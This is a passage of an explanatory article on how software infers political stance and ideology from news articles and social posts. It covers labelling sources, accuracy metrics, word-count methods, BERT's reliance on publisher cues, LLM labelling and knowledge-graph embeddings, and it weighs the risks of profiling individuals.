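# Inferring political views from social media posts and news articles, and the risks of profiling people by them

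## What a program predicts when it predicts political views

Political inference from text uses software to estimate political views from written material, chiefly news articles and social media posts. Political scientists use it to measure opinion in more text than anyone could read, and news services use it to show readers how outlets with different political leanings cover the same event. When applied to identifiable people, the same methods become political profiling, which means recording or inferring people's political views in order to study them or treat them differently. An accuracy figure means little without knowing what the program predicted, because "political views" covers several things that do not always go together.

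*Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023), a guide for political scientists, gives this example of a post: "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" The tone is happy even though the post opposes Donald Trump. The text does not settle whether the post is left-wing or right-wing, which party its author sides with, or whom its author voted for. Most readers would guess that a liberal Democrat who voted for Joe Biden wrote it, and they would often be right, but a conservative who could not stand Trump might have written the same words, and so might somebody who has never voted.

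*Sentiment* is the positive or negative emotional tone of a text. *Stance* is the position a text expresses for, against or neutral towards a named target, such as a policy or a politician. Burnham defines stance as how an individual would answer a proposition, which helps to explain why emotion is a poor guide to it. For example, "I'm voting for Joe Biden" answers a proposition without any emotional cue, and a dejected progressive could write it as easily as an enthusiast. *Ideology* is the general political position of a text or a person, usually on a left-right or liberal-conservative scale. *Political alignment* is which of two parties or camps a person sides with. A vote is narrower than political alignment because it is a single act on a particular day.

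Burnham also limits stance detection to identifying what a document expresses, so guessing someone's party from a document about something else does not count. A reader can check a stance label by rereading the text, but checking a guess about someone's party or vote requires information from outside the text.

### Where the answers come apart

The stance a sarcastic post expresses can differ from its literal meaning. Burnham pairs Trump's tweet "It's freezing and snowing in New York – we need global warming!" with the proposition that Trump supports global warming, which he thinks a human reader would infer. A reader familiar with Trump's views might instead read the tweet as mocking people who worry about the climate, and infer that he opposes climate policy. The first inference is about global warming and the second is about climate policy, so the label depends partly on which target someone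 chose beforehand and partly on whether the annotator recognizes the sarcasm.

News articles report many opinions held by people other than the reporter. If a reporter writes that a senator called a border bill "a disgrace", the stance against the bill is the senator's, but a program that doesn't track whose stance it is may credit it to the reporter. Gupta, Blodgett and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Political Rhetoric with Epistemic Stance Detection*, built a model that works clause by clause and separates what the author asserts, denies or half suggests from what other people in the text believe. They ran it on a collection of American political opinion books to see whom writers of different ideologies cite as allies and whom as bogeymen.

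A libertarian who wants low taxes and open borders is hard to place on a left-right scale. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, scores each source between −10 and +10 using a weighted average: 35% for its economic position, 35% for its social position, and 15% each for the balance of its news reporting and for editorial bias. An outlet at +8 on economics, −8 on social questions and zero on the rest would score 0, the same as an outlet with no strong opinions. The polling company Gallup avoids this problem by asking about economic and social views separately. According to Gallup's *Ideology* page, Americans have grown markedly more liberal on social issues over 25 years, while their economic views, though also more liberal than before, still lean conservative.

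A conservative who criticises a Republican may be rated as left-wing. In December 2025 six reviewers for AllSides, an American company that rates the slant of news outlets, read 15 headlines and seven articles from The Bulwark, a site founded by conservatives opposed to Trump. AllSides (2026) then moved the site's rating from Lean Right to Left, at −3.57 on a scale from −6 to +6. The reviewers may well be right that the site has drifted. One of them made an ideological complaint, that an article played down the effect of mass migration on European culture. But all three of the articles AllSides gives as examples attack Trump or his policies, and hostility to one politician is a stance rather than an ideology. The score does not show how much of the −3.57 comes from that stance and how much from the site's other views.

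Surveys show how often Americans' ideology, party and vote differ. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* reports that in 2025, 77% of Republicans called themselves conservative and 59% of Democrats called themselves liberal, while 8% of Democrats called themselves conservative. Most of the 45% who identified as independents leaned towards one party when an interviewer pressed them, but 10% of all adults leaned towards neither. In Pew Research Center's *How Republicans and Democrats See Their Own Ideology and Their Party's*, a survey of April 2026, only about a quarter of committed partisans placed themselves at the same point as their party on an 11-point scale.

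Party is a much better guide to how people vote, provided they vote. In *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, Hartig, Keeter and colleagues (2025) found that among people who voted in 2024, 95% of Republicans chose Trump and 95% of Democrats chose Kamala Harris. But 26% of eligible Americans had no record of voting in the national elections of 2020, 2022 or 2024. Among those who did not vote in 2024, 48% identified with or leaned towards the Democrats, but only 40% would have backed Harris.

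### Texts, people and outlets

A program can label the political views of a text, a person or a news outlet, but a label for one cannot safely be applied to another. According to *TikStance* (2026), a study of political conversations on TikTok, stance datasets usually label single posts without the video or replies around them. *PolitiSky24* (2025) instead labels 8,467 users of the social network Bluesky, giving each a stance towards Trump and another towards Harris based on up to 1,000 of the user's recent posts. The researchers assigned these labels with a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text that can classify when given written instructions, after testing it against human labels. Each user label has to summarize posts that may contradict one another.

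Outlet ratings lose even more detail. Ad Fontes Media, another American rating company, scores single articles and episodes and then averages them. Its chart places the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* nearer the middle than *The Wall Street Journal*, which some observers found absurd. The company explained in Poynter (2023) that most of the *Journal* articles it rated showed little bias, but several leaned hard to the right and pulled the average with them. Rogan's podcast has strongly biased episodes in both directions, which offset each other in the average. Giving a single episode the podcast's average rating would therefore misdescribe the episodes with the strongest views. Media Bias/Fact Check, whose ratings appear in 372 scholarly papers by a 2026 count, asks researchers to apply its data only to whole sources.

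Slant and bias are also not quite the same as ideology. An article can omit important facts without showing any ideology, and an openly conservative essay can still be fair to its opponents. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reviews computational work on media bias and finds the concept loosely defined, with different authors using different names for the same kind of bias.

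### Where labels come from

A classifier is a program that assigns a text or a person to one of several categories. Developers train and score it using labels, which are answers that people must supply and that developers treat as correct. Computer scientists often call these labels "ground truth", although most are less reliable than that term suggests.

Some labels are self-reports. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, used 3,511 members of the website Debate.org who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. Such a declaration is good evidence of allegiance, but it comes only from people willing to display one, and a two-party label leaves out independents. Labels for how people voted also rely on self-reports. American voter files, the lists of registered voters that states maintain, record who voted but not for whom,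 so Hartig and colleagues could check turnout against official records but had to rely on people's own reports of their choice.

When people don't state their political views, researchers use the communities they take part in as a guide. Lee and colleagues labelled Reddit users by the approval their comments earned in one of two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. This label measures acceptance by a community, and r/Conservative is named after an ideology rather than a party. Still, the label is far from arbitrary, since five people who read samples of the comments identified it correctly 85% of the time on average.

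Political labels for news outlets usually come from a panel. AllSides, whose ratings also underlie a widely used research dataset of articles, places outlets and individual writers in five categories from Left to Right. Its panels mix reviewers from the left, centre and right, and in its blind surveys members of the public rate articles with the branding removed. The company describes the result as the average judgement of Americans. The ratings therefore measure perceived slant, which depends on who does the rating. AllSides warns that a group of only liberals might rate as Center an outlet that Americans on average consider Left. A rating could also shift just because the public's views changed.

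Researchers mostly recruit annotators to read and label the posts. For *Large Language Models Unpack Complex Political Opinions through Target-Stance Extraction*, Togay, Kunneman and colleagues (2026) trained three research assistants for three weeks and had two of them read each of 1,084 Reddit posts. The two readers chose the same target from the codebook's 138 options for 568 posts. They also agreed on the stance for only 385 of those, a little over a third of all the posts. Some disagreements of this kind occur because annotators lack background knowledge. Burnham found two tweets in a standard dataset that both praise the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision, with which Trump had quarrelled. One is labelled "against Trump" and the other "neutral", apparently because only one set of annotators had heard about the quarrel. In his own collection of tweets and congressional newsletters,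 annotators disagreed on 19.5% of the documents that mentioned Trump by name and on 34% of those that did not.

### From words to a prediction

The oldest programs score a text by adding up the positive or negative values that a researcher has assigned to words in a list. This method measures sentiment reasonably well but stance much less well. *Stay Tuned*, an article on stance methods in the journal *Political Analysis*, compares word lists with two newer kinds of method: language models that researchers adapt to one task, and generative LLMs that work from a description of the task.

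Both newer families turn language into numbers. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a word, a text or an entity, arranged so that similar items have similar lists. "Tax cut" and "tax relief" have similar embeddings although they share only one word. Models learn these numbers in pretraining, when they process huge amounts of text and adjust to predict a hidden word or the next one (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*). They also pick up political associations from the text, although this stage uses no political labels.

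*Fine-tuning* is further training of such a model on labelled examples of one task. A researcher can use it to teach the model context-specific knowledge, for instance that "come and take it" signals support for gun ownership among American conservatives. Burnham puts the minimum at 1,000 to 2,000 examples, which someone must label, and a new topic may need a new set. In *zero-shot* use, the researcher describes the categories in ordinary language and asks the model to choose one, without giving it any labelled examples. If the instructions include a few examples, the method is called *few-shot*. Zero-shot use lets people with no training data and little technical skill infer political views, though they still need labels to check whether the answers are accurate.

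### How to read a score

Developers fit a program to one part of their labelled examples, the training set, and score it on the rest, the test set. Without this split, a program that had only memorised its examples would score very well. The invented numbers below show three programs sorting a test set of 100 articles, of which 20 are labelled left, 60 centre and 20 right. The middle columns show how many articles each program called left / centre / right.

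| Program | 20 left articles | 60 centre articles | 20 right articles | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0 / 60 / 0 | 0 / 20 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| B | 12 / 8 / 0 | 12 / 36 / 12 | 0 / 8 / 12 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| C | 12 / 0 / 8 | 12 / 36 / 12 | 8 / 0 / 12 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that match the label. All three programs score 0.60, even though A answers "centre" for every article. A's score is the *majority-class baseline*, the accuracy achieved by always choosing the most common category. An accuracy figure is close to useless without that baseline for comparison.

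*Macro F1* is the plain average of a program's F1 scores across categories, so the 20 left articles count as much as the 60 centre ones. Each F1 score combines precision (how many of the program's answers in that category are correct) and recall (how many of the category's true members the program finds) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). B calls 24 articles left and is correct about 12, a precision of 0.50. It finds 12 of the 20 left articles, a recall of 0.60, so its F1 for left is 0.55. A's macro F1 is low because it gets zero for both left and right. With two equally common categories, as in the study by Lee and colleagues, random guessing earns a macro F1 of about 0.5, so a score of 0.65 on such a task is closer to random guessing than to a perfect score.

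*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the program's answer and the label, counting left as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2. Lower is better. C confuses left with right 16 times, which raises its error, while B's mistakes all fall in the neighbouring category. But A does as well as B on this measure, because it always answers "centre" and so can never be off by more than one step.

The choice of test items can also make a program look more accurate than it is. Togay and colleagues scored LLMs on 200 posts drawn from those on which their annotators had agreed. With a zero-shot instruction, o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, reached an F1 of 0.71 for naming the target and 0.84 for the stance. With a few examples and short descriptions of the targets, it reached 0.76 and 0.87. Trained readers often disagreed on this task, and the test excluded the posts they disputed, so these high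 scores don't cover them. The researchers judged the model's answers on disputed posts reasonable too, but such posts have no agreed label to score against.

### Who builds these tools

Political scientists want to measure support for a candidate, or attitudes to a religious group or a public health rule, across more documents than any team could label by hand. They usually care about totals and trends, and can tolerate errors about individuals as long as the errors are not all in the same direction.

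News aggregators such as AllSides and Ground News want labels for outlets and articles so that readers can compare coverage of the same event. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a growing field of such companies, and much of their work is still manual. When its founder wrote for Poynter, Ad Fontes employed over 60 analysts, who had rated more than 60,000 items. The company serves readers and educators, as well as advertisers, who care what their ads appear beside.

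Platforms, campaigns and advertisers also have reasons to predict people's political views. Lee and colleagues note that guessing personal traits is central to how search engines and recommendation systems personalise what they show. Campaigns can buy voter files, and of the three commercial files that Hartig and colleagues used, one serves Republican and conservative organisations and another serves Democratic and progressive ones. The files don't record how each person voted, which is what a campaign most wants to know, so campaigns have to estimate it. They use the estimate for microtargeting, which means choosing or writing a message for a small group or a single person based on data about them.

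Governments have an interest in both kinds of label. AllSides says its ratings could help government institutions, among others, make better decisions, and security and immigration agencies in several countries examine social media posts directly. An agency deciding whether to admit or investigate someone needs an answer about that one person. That person bears the full effect of an error that would average out in a political scientist's study of many people.

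## How a classifier labels a news article

Early methods placed an article on a left-right scale by counting words, which anyone can check by hand. Later methods use neural networks, which can score much higher on tests but make it harder to tell what the score comes from.

### Counting words

*Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) introduced a method called Wordscores. The researcher assigns political positions to a few *reference texts*, such as party manifestos that experts have already placed. The program uses these texts to score individual words, then uses the word scores to place other texts. It ignores grammar and meaning, so it works even in languages the researcher can't read. In the paper's main illustration, the program scores 5,299 words from the British parties' 1992 manifestos and uses those scores to place the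 same parties' 1997 manifestos.

For example, opponents of the American tax on the estates of people who have died call it the "death tax", while its defenders call it the "estate tax". In this example, the reference texts are a collection of Republican speeches, scored +1, and a collection of Democratic speeches, scored −1. The counts below are invented.

| Phrase | Uses per 10,000 words, Republican | Uses per 10,000 words, Democratic | Chance that a given use is Republican | Score of the phrase |
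|---|---|---|---|---|
| "death tax" | 9 | 1 | 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9 | 0.9 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8 |
| "estate tax" | 2 | 8 | 2 ÷ (2 + 8) = 0.2 | 0.2 × (+1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 |

An article's score is the average score of the scored phrases it contains, counting every use. If an article uses "death tax" once and "estate tax" six times, it scores (1 × 0.8 + 6 × −0.6) ÷ 7 = −0.4, which is moderately left. With five uses of "death tax" and two of "estate tax", it would score +0.4, even if a left-wing columnist wrote it and used "death tax" only to ridicule the term.

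The real method averages the scores of every word that also occurs in the reference texts. Words like "the" are about equally common on both sides, so they score close to zero and pull every text towards the middle. Laver and colleagues correct for this by stretching the texts' scores until they are as spread out as those of the reference texts. They also advise against using manifestos to score speeches, since politicians use different words in writing and in speech.

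Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, used the speech of members of Congress to measure newspapers. In 2005 Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The two economists picked out 1,000 phrases that the parties used very unevenly. For each phrase they estimated how its share of a member's speech changed with the Republican vote in that member's state or district:

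phrase's share = *a* + *b* × Republican vote + error

They then counted the same phrases in 433 daily newspapers and used the equation in reverse to find the Republican vote that best fitted each newspaper's language. The result estimates how Republican a newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress. *The Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative *Washington Times* used it only 1.3 times as often.

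The measure is rough. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, its correlation with the votes of their districts was 0.61. On that basis they estimate that about 63% of the variation in slant between newspapers is noise. They also dropped one newspaper, the *Chicago Defender*, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of that score came from one phrase, "African American", which strongly predicts liberal views in Congress but, in a newspaper for Black readers in Chicago, mostly shows whom the paper writes about.

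### What a fine-tuned transformer does differently

A *transformer* is a neural network that represents each word in the context of the words around it. Most research on news articles has used a transformer called BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT splits an article into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token an embedding. The embeddings then pass through a series of layers, each of which updates every token's embedding with information from the other tokens. "Death tax" therefore gets different embeddings in a senator's press release and in a sentence that mocks the phrase, whereas a word count would treat the two uses the same.

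A final layer converts the result into three probabilities, for left, centre and right, and the program picks the highest. During fine-tuning, the program compares these probabilities with the article's label and adjusts the network's parameters (110 million in a common version of BERT) so that the correct label gets a slightly higher probability next time. It repeats this over thousands of articles.

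The network can use anything in the text that helps predict the label, including the topic, sentence length and the way a particular newsroom writes its opening paragraph, because nobody specifies which phrases matter. Some of these features have little to do with politics.

### The publisher shortcut

Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, showed how badly classifying news articles can go wrong. They collected 34,737 articles that AllSides had labelled left, centre or right, from 73 outlets and on 109 topics. Only 1,080, about 3%, had a different label from their outlet. The researchers deleted author and outlet names from the text so that a program could not simply read them.

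They then trained BERT in two ways and tested both versions on the same 1,200 articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets. The training material for the *random split* included other articles from those outlets, while the material for the *media-based split* included none.

BERT's accuracy was 79.8% with the random split but 36.8% with the media-based split, below the majority-class baseline of 41.7%. Its macro F1 with the media-based split was 0.36, higher than the baseline's 0.20 but only slightly above the roughly 0.33 expected from random guessing among three categories. Both splits used the same test articles, so harder articles can't explain the drop.

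In a side experiment, the researchers fine-tuned BERT to identify which of the 73 outlets had published an article. It was correct 80.1% of the time, although the most common outlet accounted for only 10.2% of the articles, so deleting the names had not hidden the publisher. Because 97% of the articles shared their outlet's label, BERT could label most of them correctly by recognising the outlet, with little need to learn about politics. Its results in the test with familiar outlets therefore probably reflected recognition of the publisher more than political understanding.

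This also makes the 79.8% less useful than it seems. Someone who only wants to label articles from well-known outlets can look up each outlet's rating in a list, which would give the right label about 97% of the time on this dataset. A classifier is more useful for articles from outlets that nobody has rated, or for articles that depart from their outlet's usual line.

Using a more powerful network doesn't solve the problem. Baly and colleagues ran the same comparison with an LSTM, an older and much smaller network, and its accuracy fell from 66.2% to 32.3%. BERT was more accurate than the LSTM in both tests, but its accuracy fell further. The researchers also cite earlier work on detecting propaganda, in which the performance of more powerful models dropped more on new sources.

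Besides the publisher, a classifier may rely on details of the events in its training articles. *Detecting Media Bias in News Articles using Gaussian Bias Distributions* (Chen, Stein and colleagues, 2020) used 300 articles about 100 events, with one article on each event from Fox News, *The New York Times* and *HuffPost*. Standard classifiers did poorly at separating biased articles from neutral ones, and did worst when the test events were missing from the training set. Chen, Stein and colleagues point out that a word like "irresponsible" doesn't reveal an article's side unless the program also has information about who is being criticised and where that person stands. Systems such as KGAP and KHAN are designed to supply that information from stored facts about politicians and parties.

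### Hiding the outlet from the classifier

Baly and colleagues tried two remedies, both of which change the training so that recognising the outlet no longer pays. In *adversarial training*, BERT serves as an encoder, which turns each article into an embedding. Two small classifiers then work from that embedding. One predicts the article's ideology and the other predicts its outlet. Training looks for the encoder that makes this quantity as small as possible, summed over all the training articles:

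ideology loss − λ × outlet loss

A *loss* is a number that grows as predictions get worse, and λ sets how heavily the outlet part counts. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss is low when ideology is easy to predict from the embedding and the outlet is hard to predict. The outlet classifier keeps learning to identify the outlet, and its corrections would normally make traces of the publisher clearer in the embedding. A *gradient reversal layer* flips the sign of those corrections before they reach the encoder, which pushes the encoder to remove the traces instead. With λ at 0.7, accuracy on unseen outlets rose from 36.8% to 46.2%.

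The other remedy, *triplet loss*, worked better. Before the usual fine-tuning, the researchers trained the encoder on groups of three articles about the same topic. Each group has an anchor (*a*), a positive example (*p*) with the same ideology from a different outlet, and a negative example (*n*) with a different ideology from the same outlet. The loss for each group is:

loss = max(D(*a*, *p*) − D(*a*, *n*) + ε, 0)

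D is the distance between two articles' embeddings, and ε is a safety margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and the anchor is a left-wing article on immigration. If the left-wing article from another outlet is at distance 5 and the right-wing article from the same outlet is at distance 2, the loss is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. The program has grouped the articles by publisher, so training will move their embeddings. Once the distances are 2 and 4, the sum is 2 − 4 + 1 = −1. The loss can't be negative, so it is set to zero, and this group no longer causes training to move the embeddings.

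Making the outlet harder for BERT to use raised accuracy on unseen outlets to 51.4%. The mean absolute error fell from 0.90 to 0.51, so BERT confused left with right much less often. Its earlier errors were therefore not simply due to the model being too weak for the task.

The method depends on pairs of articles from the same outlet that have different labels. At least one article in each pair must have a label that differs from the outlet's own, and the dataset has only 1,080 such articles. The 35,017 triplets must therefore have reused the same articles many times. Having more of these articles might have helped more than refining the formula.

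### Letting the outlet back in

After removing the publisher from the article's embedding, Baly and colleagues added information about the publisher separately. They turned the Twitter bios of up to 1,000 of each outlet's followers into embeddings and averaged them. They attached this average to the article's embedding just before the final layer. Accuracy on unseen outlets rose to 72.0%.

| Baly and colleagues: same 1,200 test articles | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Mean absolute error |
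|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 41.7% | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| BERT, outlets seen in training | 79.8% | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| BERT, unseen outlets | 36.8% | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| … with adversarial training | 46.2% | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| … with triplet loss | 51.4% | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Follower bios only, no article | 62.7% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Follower bios and triplet loss | 72.0% | 0.64 | 0.29 |

The bios help because people who follow an outlet tend to share its politics and often mention their views there. A program that has learned how followers of left-wing outlets describe themselves can use that to classify articles from an outlet that wasn't in its training data. The bios alone scored 62.7%, higher than any result from the article text alone. This is unsurprising, since 97% of the articles have the same label as their outlet.

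When BERT was trained in the ordinary way, adding the article to the bios barely improved the result (63.1%), because BERT's embedding mostly repeated information about the publisher. With triplet loss, the article added nine points. The text therefore did contain political information beyond the publisher's identity, but BERT only used it well after the researchers had stopped it from relying on the outlet. The bios still don't help with an article that departs from its outlet's line, and they have become harder to get because researchers have had to pay heavily for data on this scale since Twitter became X in 2023.

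Many researchers have also used the outlet to label training data, by copying its rating onto every article it publishes. This practice, known as *distant supervision*, produces huge training sets with little labelling work. *SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues, 2019) describes a large public test of it, a contest to detect hyperpartisan news, meaning news that takes an extreme left-wing or right-wing standpoint. The organisers supplied 754,000 articles with copied labels and 1,273 that people had labelled individually, some of which they kept back for testing. According to Baly and colleagues, all the best systems got their best results by training only on the hand-labelled articles.

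A few hundred careful labels were more useful for training than three-quarters of a million copied ones, perhaps partly because the test articles were also labeled by hand. The copied labels were probably also less accurate than AllSides's 97% agreement suggests. AllSides selects political stories, while automatic collection from an outlet's feed also picks up sports reports and gadget reviews. Distant supervision gives all of these the outlet's label, so football results from a hyperpartisan outlet are labeled hyperpartisan.

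### Asking a large language model

An LLM can also rely on what it learned about the publisher from pretraining, since its training data includes a lot of text about well-known outlets, probably including what people say about their politics.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, tested this with news articles from AllSides and Ad Fontes and with political YouTube videos. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to label each item liberal, neutral or conservative. GPT-4o matched 50% of the AllSides labels from the title alone and 88% from the outlet's name alone. Adding the title to the outlet's name lowered the match to 74%, which is hard to explain unless the labels mostly follow the outlet.

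The paper's main contribution is a method for choosing the examples in a few-shot prompt. For each new title, a program ranks a pool of labelled titles by how well they cover the new title's content, comparing the embeddings of individual words. It favours examples that cover different parts of the title rather than repeat one another. It then goes down the ranking and takes equal numbers of liberal, neutral and conservative examples, skipping any category that is already full. For a headline about Facebook and Twitter banning a COVID-19 video that Donald Trump had shared, the chosen examples included titles about Twitter removing a Trump retweet and Facebook labelling posts about vaccines.

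With a smaller model, Mistral, and eight examples, this method beat random selection by three to nine points, depending on the dataset. Twelve well-chosen examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from titles by five points on each dataset. The method doesn't need many labelled titles, since a pool of 500 worked nearly as well as a pool of thousands. Including the outlet's name can raise accuracy much more. With the name and twelve examples, GPT-4o reached 87% on both news datasets.

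A source's name can be useful evidence. Given only the title "Democrats introduce bill to block Trump from holding office", GPT-4o labeled the video liberal. When also given the source, the conservative channel Newsmax, it changed the label to conservative, which matched the video's content. But the name can also override the text. Haroon and colleagues found 21 test videos that came from conservative sources but were not conservative. GPT-4o labeled about 45% of them correctly from the title alone, and none when it was also given the source. Adding the name did not reduce accuracy on the 40 videos that came from liberal sources but were not liberal. These samples are small, but the 21 videos are the kind of case in which a reader would learn something new from a label for the individual item.

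Withholding the outlet's name better shows what an LLM can infer from the text. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o full articles from Baly and colleagues' dataset, without headlines or outlet names. With a short definition of each category, GPT-4o scored 62%, well above the 51.4% that BERT scored on text from outlets it had not been trained on. A longer prompt with detailed signs of left and right bias lowered GPT-4o's score to 59%. A prompt that listed well-known outlets by their leaning raised it to 68%, even though the researchers did not say which outlet had published each article. Some articles presumably name or otherwise reveal their publisher, and the researchers suspect that the model used such keywords.

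Short texts were much harder to classify, and GPT-4o scored at most 45% on snippets from newer articles, which averaged 77 words. Two trained researchers who read 60 of these snippets matched the outlet's label 90% and 82% of the time, so the snippets contained usable clues. When the researchers disagreed with the label, they had usually chosen centre for a snippet from an outlet labelled left or right. Some of these labels may be wrong for the snippet, since partisan outlets also publish neutral paragraphs.

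Wang and colleagues also showed GPT-4o's labels and explanations to 124 people who had first judged the snippets themselves. They became more confident after reading the explanations, whether or not the model's label matched the outlet's. A news service that adds a plausible explanation to each label should therefore expect readers to trust the wrong labels too.

GPT-4o is old by now, and the best models of late 2026 may well do better on all of these tests. It is hard to measure how much better, because current LLMs have been trained on text from nearly every established outlet. Removing the outlet's name from an article doesn't remove what the model has learned about the outlet's style, or even about the article itself. An LLM may also have political leanings that affect its labels.

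Fine-tuned classifiers still allow a clean test, and the gap that Baly and colleagues found remains. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026), a study of polarising news, trained a BERT model that reached a macro F1 of 0.94 at telling left from right on familiar material. Its accuracy was 75.4% on 99 articles from two outlets absent from the training data. This is clearly better than the majority-class baseline of 53%, but with only two outlets, chance differences in style could change the figure considerably. The study also reports agreement above 97% when GPT, Claude and Gemini models scored articles. The scores are therefore repeatable, but the models would also agree if they all recognised the publisher.

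### A continuous scale for German politics

Another way to avoid the shortcut is to train on something other than news. In *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026) labelled speeches from the German parliament, the Bundestag, by which parties approved of what the speaker was saying. They inferred this from stenographers' records of which parties applauded or heckled. They added 1,751 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official online voting guide in which parties state whether they agree with each proposal. An LLM then rewrote the material in several styles, including those of a child and a social media post.

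They trained 13 models on this material to estimate how likely each of six parties was to approve of a text. To turn the six probabilities into one score, they drew the parties as arrows of equal length on a half-circle. Die Linke, the most left-wing party, points left at −90°, the economically liberal FDP points straight up at 0°, and the far-right AfD points right at +90°. They placed the other three using the parties' Wahl-O-Mat answers. The distance between two parties is the share of questions on which they disagreed, counting half a disagreement when only one of them was neutral. The Greens were at distance 0.208 from Die Linke and 0.547 from the FDP, which puts them at −90° × 0.547 ÷ (0.547 + 0.208) = −65.2°.

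To score a text, the program multiplies each party's arrow by that party's probability and adds the results. The score is the combined arrow's angle divided by 90°, and it ranges from −1 to +1. One example sentence in the paper calls for good daycare, all-day schools and flexible working so that families can choose. A model assigned probabilities of 0.45 to the FDP, 0.28 to the Greens and 0.27 to the Social Democrats, and very little to the other parties. The combined arrow points about 30° to the left, which gives a score of −0.33.

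The researchers then scored political articles from 33 German newspapers, none of which had supplied the ideological labels for training. They averaged the scores for each newspaper and compared the averages with ratings from a public survey. The best model was off by an average of 0.185 on a scale two units long. Adjusting the party arrows reduced the error to 0.172, but the researchers made that adjustment on the same 33 newspapers, so 0.185 is the fairer figure. This is a good result for unseen outlets, but it doesn't show how accurate the score of a single article is, because each average covers many articles and individual errors can cancel out. The researchers also scored individual tweets by members of parliament and compared each score with the author's party. Accuracy was between 50% and 65% for short tweets and reached 86% only for those of 100 words or more.

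As in Media Bias/Fact Check's weighted averages, opposite positions can cancel out. If a text appeals to both Die Linke and the AfD, small probabilities for the parties in between determine the score. This could easily happen with articles about weapons. Schneider and colleagues list an end to weapons exports as a typical topic of the far left of the scale and an end to weapons supplies for Ukraine as a typical topic of the far right. An article that argued for both might be scored as centrist, although centrist parties would be the least likely to agree with it.

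## What knowledge graphs of political entities add

Suppose a writer complains that Ted Cruz, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley have "once again put their donors ahead of their voters". A reader who knows that all three are Republican senators will probably guess that the writer is liberal, but one who has never heard of them can tell little more than that the writer is annoyed. A classifier trained on a few thousand articles often lacks this background information too, especially when an article criticizes politicians who did not appear in the training data.

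Human readers say they use this kind of background. Ko, Jeon and colleagues (2023), in *KHAN*, gave six articles to 136 paid online respondents and asked them to rate 13 possible clues to an article's politics from 1 to 5. The people an article mentions scored 3.94, about the same as its tone (3.93) and a little below its keywords (4.01) and context (4.19).

A knowledge graph can supply such background to a program. It stores facts as *triples*, each made up of a head, a relation and a tail:

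- (Joe Biden, affiliated to, Democratic Party)
- (Ted Cruz, from, Texas)
- (Ted Cruz, strongly oppose, liberal values)

These examples come from a graph that Feng, Chen and colleagues (2021) built in *KGAP* to classify American news. The graph has 1,071 entities and 10,703 triples. The entities include presidents, Supreme Court justices, members of Congress, governors, states and parties, and most of the facts about them come from Wikipedia.

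For ideology, KGAP uses scorecards from two organisations with opposite politics, the AFL-CIO, a federation of American labour unions, and Heritage Action, a conservative campaign group. Both score members of Congress from 0 to 100. KGAP converts a score of 90 or more into "strongly favour", 75 to 90 into "favour", 25 to 75 into "neutral", 10 to 25 into "oppose" and anything lower into "strongly oppose". Henry Cuellar, a Texas Democrat, comes out as neutral towards liberal values, so the graph adds some information to his party label.

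### Turning triples into embeddings

KGAP gets its embeddings from a 2013 method called TransE, which gives one to every entity and every relation and adjusts them until, for each true triple,

head + relation ≈ tail

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the Republican Party is at (4, 3), the Democratic Party is at (4, −3) and the relation "affiliated to" is (3, 0). If Cruz starts at (1, −1), adding the relation gives (4, −1). This point is 4 units from the Republican Party and 2 from the Democratic Party, so the embeddings currently place him in the Democratic Party instead of the Republican Party.

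TransE corrects this by comparing each true triple with a false one, made by swapping in a wrong entity. Its loss has the same form as the triplet loss that Baly and colleagues used on articles:

loss = max(distance for true triple − distance for false triple + margin, 0)

With a margin of 1, the loss is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, and training moves Cruz upwards. Once he is at (1, 2), the distances are 1 and 5 and the loss is zero. In practice, training also moves the parties and the relation.

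Cotton and Hawley end up close to Cruz because the same relation has to map all three to the same party. This closeness lets a classifier apply what it learned from articles that attack Cruz to an article that attacks Hawley, even if Hawley never appeared in its training articles.

Some facts bring political opponents closer together. Cruz and Cuellar are both from Texas, so adding the vector for "from" to either man's vector should give the vector for Texas. An exact fit would put the two men at the same point even though they belong to opposing parties, so TransE can only fit these facts approximately. Some later methods replace the addition with more flexible operations. Feng and colleagues tried four alternatives to TransE, and none did better.

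### How KGAP combines facts with text

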